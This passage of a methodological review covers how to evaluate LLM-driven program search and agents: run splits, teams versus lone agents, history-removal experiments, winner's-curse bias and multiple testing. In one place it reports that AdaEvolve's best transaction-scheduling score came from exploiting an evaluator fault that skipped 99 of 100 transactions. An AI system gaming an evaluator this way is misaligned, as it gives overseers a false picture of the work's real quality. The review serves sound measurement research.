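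However, stopping blind runs early would gain nothing, because the leading run always survives and the final result is still the best of the same total number of draws. The schedule beat five randomly chosen harnesses on 11 of the 12 pairs, which suggests that later draws in a leading run are better than those in a lagging one. This could be because the leading run's harness suits the problem or because it has better programs to build on.

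The lead over the baseline is less uniform. More than 60% of it comes from a single pair, Qwen2.5-3B on the Heilbronn problem, where the average rose from 24.5% to 35.1%. With Qwen3-4B on the same problem, five baseline runs did better than the schedule. The logs contain only five runs of each harness per pair, and the reported standard error of 0.02 points accounts for randomness in the simulation but not for chance variation in those runs.

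### More runs or longer runs

A fixed budget can be split into many short runs or a few long ones. Oved and colleagues compared the possible splits using logs from EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, with 40 runs of 200 iterations per method and task. For every number of runs k and every length t, they took each run's best score by iteration t, found the highest of these scores in each subset of k runs, and averaged over all such subsets.

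With blind sampling, only the total number of draws, k × t, would matter, so four runs of 200 draws would be equivalent to 40 runs of 20, since both total 800. If a few long runs do better, later draws come from a better distribution than early ones, which is search progress. If many short runs do better, runs are getting stuck, and restarting helps more than continuing. The table shows the best split, as runs × iterations, at about a tenth of the full budget.

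| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Cloudcast | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

In six of the nine cases, the best split used runs of more than 100 iterations, which suggests that the search was still making progress well into the run. But each best split was chosen from many, all calculated from the same 40 runs, and others may have scored almost as well. For example, EvoX and OpenEvolve seem to need opposite strategies on PRISM, but a full-length EvoX run averages 26.254 and the best of 40 reaches 26.256, so the choice makes little difference once the runs are long.

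On transaction scheduling, Oved and colleagues conclude that AdaEvolve wastes its budget after 40 iterations. But AdaEvolve's highest score comes from the exploit that skips 99 of 100 transactions. The 40-iteration figure therefore mostly reflects how soon a run found the fault in the evaluator, and is a poor guide to how long a search that doesn't exploit the evaluator should run.

Wang and colleagues' lone agents got stuck on the graph-classification task, averaging 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two agents averaged 57.6 after six hours. If the second six hours had been as productive as a fresh start, the 12-hour agents would also have averaged about 57.6. However, the six-hour scores come from the same 12-hour sessions, and an agent with a six-hour limit might have planned its time differently.

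### Rankings that change with the number of runs

The number of runs can also change which method scores highest. On Cloudcast, EvoX has the lowest average for a single run but the highest score among 40 runs. The table multiplies the Cloudcast scores by 1,000 and the Heilbronn scores by 100.

| Method | Cloudcast, one run | Cloudcast, best of 40 | Heilbronn, one run | Heilbronn, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
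| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

Such a reversal makes sense if one method has a lower average but a longer upper tail. On Cloudcast, AdaEvolve is the better choice for a single run, but EvoX may be better for the best of 40. Oved and colleagues conclude that papers should report results over a range of budgets, which seems right even if some of their reversals are due to chance.

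The scores for one run are fairly reliable because they are averages over 40 runs, but each score for 40 runs is just the highest in a log of 40. If the three methods were equivalent, each would have a one in three chance of producing the best of the 120 runs. On Heilbronn, EvoX leads AdaEvolve by only 0.7%. Its lead on Cloudcast is much larger but could come from a single run. If only one of the 40 EvoX runs beat AdaEvolve's best, another 40 EvoX runs would include none that did about 36% of the time.

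Oved and colleagues also estimated how often a smaller budget ranks the methods differently from the full budget, by comparing the two rankings in each of 2,000 resamples of the runs. The rate of disagreement falls to zero at the full budget by construction, even for three copies of the same method, so it can't show that the ranking at 40 runs is correct. A ranking by the best of ten would be more reliable, because the top run in a log of 40 would then have a weight of only 25%.

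### Teams against lone agents

Several agents can also work as a team and share what they find during the run. Wang and colleagues assigned no roles and gave each agent its own workspace, along with a forum where agents could post their results and read their teammates'. A team's score is the best submission by any member. A team of ten therefore has ten chances at a high score, and the fair comparison is with the best of ten agents working alone.

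They compared 10 or 11 teams on each of their 12 tasks with the roughly 100 lone agents described earlier. All agents used Qwen3.8-27B and had the same amount of time on any one task. The table gives the difference between one team and 10 lone agents in standard errors of the team average, which leave out the uncertainty in the lone agents' figures.

| Task | Best of 10 lone agents | Average team of 10 | Difference, in standard errors | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of 10 teams |
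|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity inversion | 21.0 | 22.3 | 0.8 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Groundwater source | 79.9 | 76.5 | −0.6 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graph classification | 69.1 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Advert placement | 74.5 | 74.3 | −0.4 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Proof formalisation | 12.2 | 23.2 | 2.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Expert load balancing | 0.720 | 0.643 | −1.1 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Active learning | 0.520 | 0.530 | 2.1 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
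| Browser exploit | 4.98 | 5.40 | 1.4 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| GPU program: linear attention | 11.21 | 13.12 | 3.8 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| GPU program: decoding | 1.77 | 1.33 | −2.1 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| GPU program: vision network | 5.65 | 6.74 | 3.4 | 6.29 | 8.33 |
| Cantilever design | 11.06 | 11.60 | 14 | 11.50 | 11.70 |

The average team beat the expected best of ten lone agents on eight of the twelve tasks. If teams had no advantage, they would win at least eight about 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The size of the differences is more convincing, because four wins exceed three standard errors and only one loss exceeds two. That loss was on a task where almost every attempt failed, so the agents had little to share.

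On the linear-attention task, eight of the ten teams beat every lone agent. If a team performed exactly like the best of ten lone agents, then ten teams would be exchangeable with 100 lone agents split into ten groups of ten, each scored by its best member. The top eight of these 20 would all be teams only about once in 2,800 times. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even after allowing for the fact that this task was picked as the most favourable of 12.

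Ten teams, with 100 agents in total, beat 100 lone agents on ten tasks. The figures for single tasks are uncertain because the best of ten teams is practically the highest score among the ten or 11 team runs logged. Comparing five teams with 50 lone agents relies somewhat less on the top run, and teams won on 11 tasks. However, teams used more tokens per agent than lone agents on some tasks, up to 2.2 times as many.

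Cooperation added nothing when two agents worked together for six hours on graph classification. They averaged 57.4 points, while the better of two agents that worked separately for six hours averaged 57.6. Both scores were well above the 52.7 of one agent that worked for 12 hours, so the pair's advantage over that agent came from having a second attempt.

How agents cooperate matters too. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned the work, teams did worse than the same number of lone agents on all three tasks with reported results. (A fourth task is missing because its evaluator often crashed.) The workers could share findings only through the manager and often had to wait for it.

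Results were also more mixed with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams led at every budget on three of eight tasks, though on one of these their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. Lone agents were slightly ahead on proof formalisation, and they did so well on several tasks that cooperation could add little.

Sharing can also reduce the variety that selection depends on. In one team of nine, after one agent found a new solution, six of its eight teammates resubmitted it within ten minutes. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100, it scored below the best of ten separate teams of ten, and on two of them it scored below the best of 100 lone agents. They had only one or two teams of 100 per task. The forum index also showed these teams only the newest posts and unread ones, so poor access to older findings may have contributed to the lower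 scores.

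## Experiments that remove the agent's history

A search run and an independent sampler usually differ in more than the history given to the model, for example in prompts and cost per draw. A *history-removal experiment* keeps the model, task, evaluator and number of draws the same, and changes only the information the model is given about its earlier attempts. If the best score falls without the history, the history was making later draws better, which is about the most direct evidence of search progress available.

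### Four versions of the same run

| Version | What the model sees before each draw |
|---|---|
| Fresh start | The task description |
| Attempts only | The task description and all earlier candidates, without scores |
| Attempts and scores | The task description, all earlier candidates and their scores |
| Current best only | The task description and the best candidate so far |

When every draw starts fresh, the draws are independent samples. Comparing them with draws where the model sees its earlier attempts, but not their scores, shows the effect of seeing its own work. This effect can be positive or negative, because the model may avoid what it has already tried or copy it. Adding the scores to the history then shows the effect of feedback.

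Giving the agent only the current best candidate tests whether building on that candidate helps. Hill sampling (Beck et al., 2026) works this way, sampling edits to the best verified solution. If the agent does better with the current best than from a fresh start, the search is making progress, but the agent may not be learning anything. Showing that an agent learns from its experiments, as Karpathy claimed for autoresearch, requires it to do better with all attempts and scores than with only the current best.

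At the first draw, there are no earlier candidates to show, so all four versions have the same prompt and any difference in their results is noise. A longer prompt could change the results by itself, so some experiments add a version with irrelevant text of similar length.

### Earlier attempts without scores

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared starting fresh with showing the model only its earlier attempts. They used AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. In the parallel version, the model solved each problem several times from scratch, and its most common answer counted. In the sequential version, the prompt contained its earlier answers and the instruction "Please re-answer", for up to eight rounds, and its last answer counted. In both versions, the model got no feedback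 on whether its answers were right. Parallel sampling did better, most clearly with the Qwen3 models and the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

A majority vote over eight fresh answers has an obvious advantage over the last of eight sequential answers. But the gap remained when Gu and colleagues also took a majority vote over the sequential answers, and it remained or grew when a perfect judge picked the best answer from each set. This last test is a best-of-k comparison, so fresh attempts included a correct answer more often than the same number of sequential attempts.

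The length of the prompt doesn't explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming problems in a single fresh attempt and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the problem. Taking the best of eight attempts, it solved 77.8% either way.

Copying is a more likely reason. When the prompt included earlier solutions, the models spent far fewer tokens on thinking and wrote more similar solutions. The average similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs was 0.88 with fresh starts and 0.96 in a chain, on a measure where identical texts score 1.

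Gu and colleagues also put a chain of earlier solutions into the prompt and drew several new solutions from it. The earlier solutions raised the success rate when they drew only one new solution, but a fresh prompt without that history did better when they drew several. History thus seems to have improved the average draw while reducing the variety that best-of-k selection depends on.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models resubmitted exactly the same program after it had failed. Qwen3 Coder Flash did so in 48% of its revisions, so five of its attempts contained only about three different programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may resubmit failed programs less often.

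### From a verdict to detailed feedback

Yen and colleagues gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure, and compared this with five independent attempts. The comparison includes DKR, a set of tasks that require applying specialist knowledge. In one task, the model reviews a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement in the grading rubric.

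For five models, Yen and colleagues took the requirements that the first attempt failed and counted how many the best attempt met.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh start) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and comments from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and comments from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

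The best of five attempts met 36.5% of the requirements that the first had missed. This gain is due entirely to selection, because the model never saw its first attempt. Someone who saw only the sequential versions would probably have credited these repairs to revision. Showing the model its earlier answers with a verdict or a critic's comments made no clear difference. Feedback helped only when the critic had the rubric.

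The study found that on 28 DKR tasks from the same benchmark, sequential attempts with feedback solved up to 50%, while independent attempts solved at most about 14%. These two percentages come from different models. Claude Opus 4.7 solved two tasks with independent attempts and 14 with feedback, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved four and 12. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference for Opus. Even if no task was solved both ways, a split of 14 to 2 or better in favor of feedback would occur by chance only about once in 500 times.

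The timing of the successes also suggests progress. Across five models with 30 tasks each, the first attempt solved 3% of the tasks. The second, third and fourth attempts solved 12%, 12% and 13% of the tasks still unsolved, and the fifth solved 2%. With independent sampling, this rate should fall from one attempt to the next, because the easier tasks are solved first.

This is search progress, but much of it may come from the critic. Opus wrote its own comments and could see the grading rubric as it did so, while the independent sampler received no information from the rubric. A closer control would add the critic's comments on another model's attempt to each fresh prompt. If this control also reached 50%, the gain would come from knowing the rubric, and the model's own history would have added nothing.

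In programming, it can be enough to tell the model only whether its attempt passed or failed. The table shows the share of 40 HumanEval Pro tasks that each model solved within five attempts.

| Model | Fresh start | Told only that the code failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
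| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Sonnet gained 26 points from feedback that its code was wrong, presumably because it could infer the reason itself, while Qwen3 Coder Flash gained nothing. On a second programming benchmark, MBPP Pro, Sonnet gained 17 points and Qwen3 Coder Flash gained 3.

The last column is harder to interpret because, after each failure, the model saw up to two failed tests, usually with the expected output, and the same tests decided whether the next attempt passed. Feedback can also fill gaps in the task description. In 15 of the 100 programming tasks, the tests called a function that the prompt never named, so the model could only guess the name or get it from feedback. Yen and colleagues excluded these 15 tasks but note that other defects may remain.

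### Why the studies disagree

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) obtained both results on the same benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They gave three models five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the sequential version, the model saw a summary of its previous attempt. When neither version had access to the tests, parallel sampling solved 72.3% of the tasks on average and sequential refinement solved 69.3%. When both had access, sequential refinement solved 87.1% and parallel sampling 82.0%, and sequential refinement did better with all three models.

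Access to the tests gave the sequential version a pass or fail result, but it also changed which attempts counted. Without tests, the model picked the best parallel attempt, while only the last sequential attempt counted. With tests, any passing attempt counted in either version. A sequential chain that finds a correct solution and then spoils it therefore fails without tests but succeeds with them.

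| Comparison | Feedback in the sequential version | What counted | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, mathematics | None | Majority answer against last answer | Parallel |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues, without tests | None | Attempt the model picked against last attempt | Parallel |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues, with tests | Pass or fail | Any passing attempt | Sequential |
| Yen and colleagues, DKR | Comments based on the rubric | Any passing attempt | Sequential |
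| Gu and colleagues, programming with hidden tests | Errors on the tests that decide the score | Best attempt on those tests | Equal for two of three models, parallel for one |

Roughly, parallel sampling works better when the model has to judge its own work, and sequential attempts do better as the feedback reveals more about why an attempt failed. A verdict alone helps if the model can find the reason for the failure, as Sonnet often can in programming, but it doesn't help on DKR, where the model can't see the grading criteria.

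In the last row, detailed feedback that included errors on the hidden tests let the sequential version match parallel sampling but not beat it. Before Gu and colleagues added this feedback, the model saw errors only on a few public tests, and a chain ended as soon as its program passed them. Chains that ended this way often had fewer draws than the parallel version, so part of the original gap came from stopping early.

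All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress. In the podcast task, GPT-5.2 went from failing four requirements to failing one over its first four attempts. The fifth attempt fixed the remaining problem but broke a requirement that the fourth had met. The task counts as unsolved, as it would if the model had never improved.

Methods given the same number of attempts may use different amounts of computation. In Gu and colleagues' chains, later attempts used fewer thinking tokens than fresh ones, so parallel sampling used more computation for the same number of attempts. Yen and colleagues found that sequential attempts often solved more tasks for the same money, partly because both methods stopped at the first success. But on DKR they counted only the cost of the model that answered, not that of the critic that commented after every failure.

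Wang, Zhu and colleagues also doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 to ten parallel attempts, which solved 88.7% of the tasks, compared with 90.4% for five sequential attempts. The difference is less than two tasks, but the result suggests that sequential refinement would still have been competitive if each sequential attempt had used as much of the budget as two parallel ones.

### How much of the history helps

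An experiment can also shorten the agent's history instead of removing it entirely. In Gu and colleagues' experiments without feedback, showing the model only its last answer worked slightly better than showing all its earlier answers. Yen and colleagues found that replacing the full text of earlier attempts with a summary lowered the success rate by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and by 6.1 points on DKR, but made little difference in programming. The results may differ because an old answer without feedback mostly gives the model something to copy, while one with detailed feedback also shows what to fix.

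None of these comparisons includes a condition where the model sees only its best attempt so far. The last attempt may be worse than an earlier one, and on a pass/fail task there is no obvious best among several failures. The comparisons therefore don't measure how much seeing failed attempts helps beyond seeing the current best, which matters most for judging a claim like Karpathy's.

Experiments with games come somewhat closer. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it, and scores higher if it needs fewer moves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran the same agent on 25 games with and without two files of its own notes. With Claude Opus 4.8, the notes raised the average score from 43.3 to 59.3, a difference of about three standard errors across games. With GPT-5.6 Terra, they raised it from 21.1 to 25.9, about one standard error. When the agents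 could also write tools and instructions for themselves, the average was 77.5 with Opus and 38.2 with Terra.

The agent without notes could still look back at earlier screens, so the experiment removed only part of its history. The experiment is good evidence that notes helped Opus, but it had no parallel version, so it is not good evidence that one long game beats the best of several short ones.

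### What carries over from earlier tasks

An agent may also learn something on one task that helps with the next. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by letting a model revise its own harness on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, choosing the version that did best on another ten, and running it on the remaining 34. The revised harness solved 63.2% of those tasks, the same share as the original.

Qin and colleagues compared persistent agents with reset agents. The persistent agents kept their session, files and results through a series of three to five related tasks, such as traffic forecasts for different road networks, while the reset agents began each task with a new session and an empty workspace. Each agent had 30 minutes per task, and 32 of the tasks came after at least one other in their series. Both kinds of agent could see their earlier attempts at the current task, so the experiment tests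 learning across tasks, not search progress within a run.

The main measure is an agent's best score so far on hidden test data, averaged over the 30 minutes. Until an agent submits a valid solution, its score counts as zero. An agent that submits the same solution nine minutes sooner therefore raises its average by 30% of that solution's score, even though it found nothing better.

The table gives the persistent agents' gains in points out of 100. The estimate for the earlier start is the reset agent's final score multiplied by the share of the 30 minutes that was saved, which slightly overstates the effect.

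| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution, persistent / reset | Gain in main measure | Estimated gain from the earlier start | Gain in first solution | Gain at equal number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | 21.3 | 22 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 | 20.9 | 20 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | 7.5 | 9 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6.1 / 8.5 | 6.1 | 6 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
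| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 / 9.2 | 3.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The last column controls for the number of draws. It compares only the first min(n_S, n_R) valid candidates from each run, where n_S is the number the persistent run produced and n_R the number the reset run produced. If one run produced four and the other six, it compares the first four from each. The control seems to match runs by number of candidates rather than by time because the head start would otherwise still affect the comparison.

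Averaged over the five agents, the gain falls from 11.8 points to 1.8, so about 15% of it remains, and most of that comes from Sonnet. The remaining gain is no larger than the average gain in the first solution, 2.4 points, which suggests that the persistent agents started better but didn't search better afterwards. When Qin and colleagues subtracted each run's first score as well, the persistent version was slightly behind for all five agents. This last control slightly disadvantages the persistent version, because a better first solution leaves less room for improvement.

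Part of the head start came from avoiding broken submissions. Sonnet's share of failed attempts fell from 31% to 8% when it kept its state. The control counts only valid candidates, so it doesn't measure this benefit.

By the deadline, the reset agents had almost caught up with the persistent agents. The persistent agents' average lead in best score so far fell from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 15.7 after half and 1.2 at the end. Only Sonnet's final submissions were clearly better with persistent state, by 7.6 points.

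Most of these results come from a single pair of runs. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, and its gain in the main measure varied by up to 7.1 points. They call this variation small relative to the overall effects, which is fair for Kimi and Sonnet, but it is about as large as the gain for Opus and larger than the gains for the two GPT models.

A smaller experiment tested whether the content of the experience mattered. The agent started each task in an energy forecasting series with a fresh session and received notes from earlier tasks in the series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Relevant notes raised Sonnet's final score by 14.7 points compared with no notes, and unrelated notes raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8. At least some of the unrelated notes also dealt with forecasting, so general advice may have helped.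 The runs without notes may instead have gone badly by chance, since there were only four tasks.

Relevant notes can also make results worse. On one of these tasks, Sonnet followed a recommendation in its notes to use a particular kind of model, stuck with it, and finished with an error of 0.588. With unrelated notes it tried more approaches and reached 0.543, and without any notes it reached 0.538.

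## Measuring the winner again

An agent can use its history well and still end a run with a candidate barely better than the baseline. The winning score alone doesn't show whether this happened, because the harness chose the candidate for that score, and with a noisy evaluator a high score is partly luck. *Selection bias*, or the winner's curse, is the amount by which a winner's measured score overstates its true quality because of this choice.

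### How much of the lead is real

Suppose the true scores F of the candidates vary normally around a mean μ with variance a, and each measurement adds an independent normal error with variance b. Measured scores then have variance a + b, and their covariance with the true scores is a. For normal variables, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line, with a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor:

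$$E[F \mid \text{score} = x] = \mu + \frac{a}{a+b}\,(x - \mu).$$

This also holds for the winner. The other scores determine whether a candidate wins, but once we know its own score, they add no information about its F. The winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is therefore a/(a + b) of its measured lead.

The best of 100 draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation here is √(a + b). If a and b are both 1, the measured lead averages 3.55 and the true lead 1.77, so on average half the lead disappears when the winner is measured again. If a is 0, as for the die, the measured lead averages 2.51√b and all of it disappears. The number of draws doesn't affect the share that disappears, so more draws increase the true lead and the overstatement in proportion.

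Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The formula above is a simple example of the Bayesian corrections they proposed. With three equally good options and a standard error of 1 for each estimate, the winner's true value is on average 0.85 below its estimate. The shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard error apart.

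In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested a version of the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. They picked the best of four rewrites on a small set of questions, then measured its lead over the average rewrite on other questions. Across nine settings, the share of the lead that remained differed from the formula's prediction by 0.06 on average. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained.

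A candidate can really be better than the average candidate and still be no better than the baseline. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat the current instruction. When most edits do harm, many of the accepted ones passed by luck. An edit that is truly worse than the current version by one standard error of the comparison still passes a keep-if-better check 16% of the time, and when it passes, its measured gain averages about half a standard error.

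### What repeated measurement buys

Averaging r measurements of every candidate reduces the noise variance from b to b/r, so the share of the lead that remains when the winner is measured again rises to a/(a + b/r). When a = b, that share is 50% for one measurement, 80% for four and 91% for ten. On a fixed budget, though, more measurements per candidate mean fewer candidates. The table assumes a = b = 1 and a budget of 100 measurements.

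| Candidates | Measurements of each | Measured lead of the winner | True lead | Share that vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 50% |
| 50 | 2 | 2.75 | 1.84 | 33% |
| 25 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 9% |

The true lead hardly changes between one and four measurements per candidate. At this noise level, repeating measurements makes the reported score more accurate but doesn't lead to a much better candidate. Repetition helps more when the noise is larger. If b is nine times a, measuring ten candidates ten times each gives a true lead of 1.12, compared with 0.79 for measuring 100 candidates once.

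Repeating only the winner and the baseline takes far fewer measurements. The winner's new score has no selection bias because its errors didn't influence the choice, but the analyst has to discard the original score. Averaging the original score with nine new ones would leave a tenth of the bias.

### Reported and real gains

Hu and Tang also ran complete self-improvement loops. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection questions. They then tested each final instruction on 600 held-out questions. In a study whose hypotheses they had fixed in advance, the final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy when there were 16 selection questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

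The next table shows the gains, in points, from later experiments that started with an already good instruction or program. GEPA is a prompt optimizer that analyzes a program's failures and then rewrites its instruction. In TREC and Banking77, a model sorts questions into categories.

| Method | Task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
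|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Simple loop | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 questions, the reported improvements are nearly worthless here. But the real improvement can still be large when the reported one is inflated. When GEPA started from a simple program on TREC, it reported an improvement of 38.8 points, and the real improvement was 19.2.

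Hu and Tang scored the first instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This check took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop and removed the average bias. It also reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as many of the gains, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions.

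Stricter rules for accepting changes were less useful. With 16 questions, a standard significance test lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected too many good rewrites. Hu and Tang did not replicate the deterioration reported in *PACE*. On Banking77, their loops with 16 questions finished 0.6 ± 0.7 points below where they started, while the selection score rose by 12.5 points. For a loop like this, it seems better to accept changes freely and measure the result separately at the end.

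### Agent scaffolds chosen on 90 answers

An agent scaffold is a program that combines several model calls to answer one question. Gideoni and colleagues compared three ways of searching for scaffolds that solve problems from AIME, the mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve and a system called ADAS developed scaffolds from earlier ones, while independent sampling generated 50 from scratch. The researchers ran each scaffold three times on the 30 questions from the 2024 competition, then tested each method's highest-scoring scaffold on the 2025 questions.

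All three winners lost more than 10 points of accuracy on the test. A hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote over five or ten answers lost only about 5 and finished ahead of all three. Its drop suggests that the 2025 questions were harder, so selection bias can't account for the whole loss. But when Gideoni and colleagues ran the winners ten more times on the 2024 questions, the winners' accuracy was also lower than the search had reported, and harder questions can't explain that drop. The new scores showed no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling.

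The drop is about as large as one would expect. For a majority vote over five answers, Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 points would require more than 60 evaluations of each question. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three evaluations. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points too high by luck. Adding 5 points for the harder test gives an expected drop of about 10 points.

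Their remedy is an *evaluation cascade*, which scores every scaffold on a few answers, then runs the top 20% many more times and chooses among those. This takes about half as much compute as measuring every scaffold thoroughly. They also replaced the average score with the probability that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each rival. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that did better on the test than any of the earlier winners, but only about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which takes a few lines of code.

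A cascade reduces selection bias without removing it, because its last stage also picks a winner. If ten equally good scaffolds reach a stage with ten evaluations per question, the winner's score will still be almost 2 points too high. The final figure has to come from answers that neither stage used, and Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300.

### Hiding the evaluation from the agent

In many machine-learning searches, the agent writes the code that scores its own work. It may split the data differently each time, so a candidate can win because of a lucky split, and a bug can produce a perfect score that no later candidate can beat. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) takes all scoring out of the agent's control. Its system splits the labelled data once, and agents train models on 80% of it. The system scores every candidate on another 10% and shows the agents only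 the score. It uses the last 10% only after the search, to choose the final submission.

The test ran the system three times on each of 30 past Kaggle contests. A submission's percentile rank is where it would have finished among the human entrants, with 100 being the best.

| Version of AIRA2 | Rank after 24 hours | Rank after 72 hours | Gold medals after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 83.1 | 41% |
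| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 71.8 | 76.0 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, agents score their own work | 56.8 | 56.3 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, every attempt starts from scratch | 64.0 | 65.2 | 24% |

Hidden evaluation raised the rank after 24 hours by 15.0 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, though the paper's text gives 13.0 points. Without hidden evaluation, the agents gained nothing from another two days of search. The share of gold medals barely changed, so hidden evaluation probably helped mostly by preventing bad submissions rather than by improving the best ones.

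Choosing the final submission on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on the separate selection data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that earlier systems deteriorated because of inconsistent scoring rather than overfitting to their validation data. This is plausible for runs of this length, but the experiment changed several things at once, including who computes the score and whether the split stays fixed. Choosing each submission by its test score would have added only about 4 points, and part of that gain would be luck, because it means picking the highest of many noisy scores.

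In the last row of the table, agents that built on earlier solutions finished 7.8 points ahead of agents that always started afresh with the same evaluation and hardware, and 10.8 points ahead after 72 hours. But agents that started afresh with hidden evaluation finished 7 points ahead of agents that built on earlier solutions with self-reported scores. That difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it is at most weak evidence that reliable scoring helped more than the search method.

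AIRA2's rank of 81.5 also beats the strongest rival's 72.7, but AIRA2 used eight graphics cards and the rival used one. AIRA2's rank was 71.7 after three hours, when it had used the same 24 card-hours as the rival.

### Many claims from one run

A search that announces every new best makes many claims, and each could be false. Suppose a candidate no better than the baseline passes the test with probability 0.001. Among N independent candidates of this kind, the chance that at least one passes is

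$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N.$$

If no candidate is a real improvement and each is tested independently at a threshold of 0.001, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.5% for 100 candidates and 50% for 700, roughly the number of changes in Karpathy's two-day run. A rule that applies to single records, like the one in the nanoGPT speedrun (a contest to train a small model quickly), doesn't limit the error of the whole series. One way to limit it is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests, so keeping the total below 5% over 100 tests requires a threshold of 0.0005 for each. The count has to include every candidate that could have led to a claim, not just those that did.

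This correction is too strict when the candidates resemble each other, because a hundred near-copies of one program provide far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score. The economist Halbert White solved this problem in 2000 with his Reality Check, which tests whether the best of many forecasting models or trading rules tried on the same price history beats the baseline by more than luck would explain.

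To apply the test to a search run, the analyst needs every candidate's score on every question. The analyst calculates each candidate's average lead over the baseline and notes the largest, then draws questions at random with replacement, using the same draw for all candidates, and recalculates the leads. Subtracting each candidate's original lead from its new one leaves only the noise. The largest of these differences is a lead the best candidate could have got by luck. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times, and the p-value is the share of these largest differences that are at least as large as the winner's actual lead.

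The winner of 100 independent candidates with equal noise must lead by about 3.28 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, while a single candidate needs 1.64. If the 100 candidates are identical copies, the test correctly requires only 1.64. The harness has to keep the discarded candidates' scores, because testing only the survivors introduces the same selection bias that affects the winning score.

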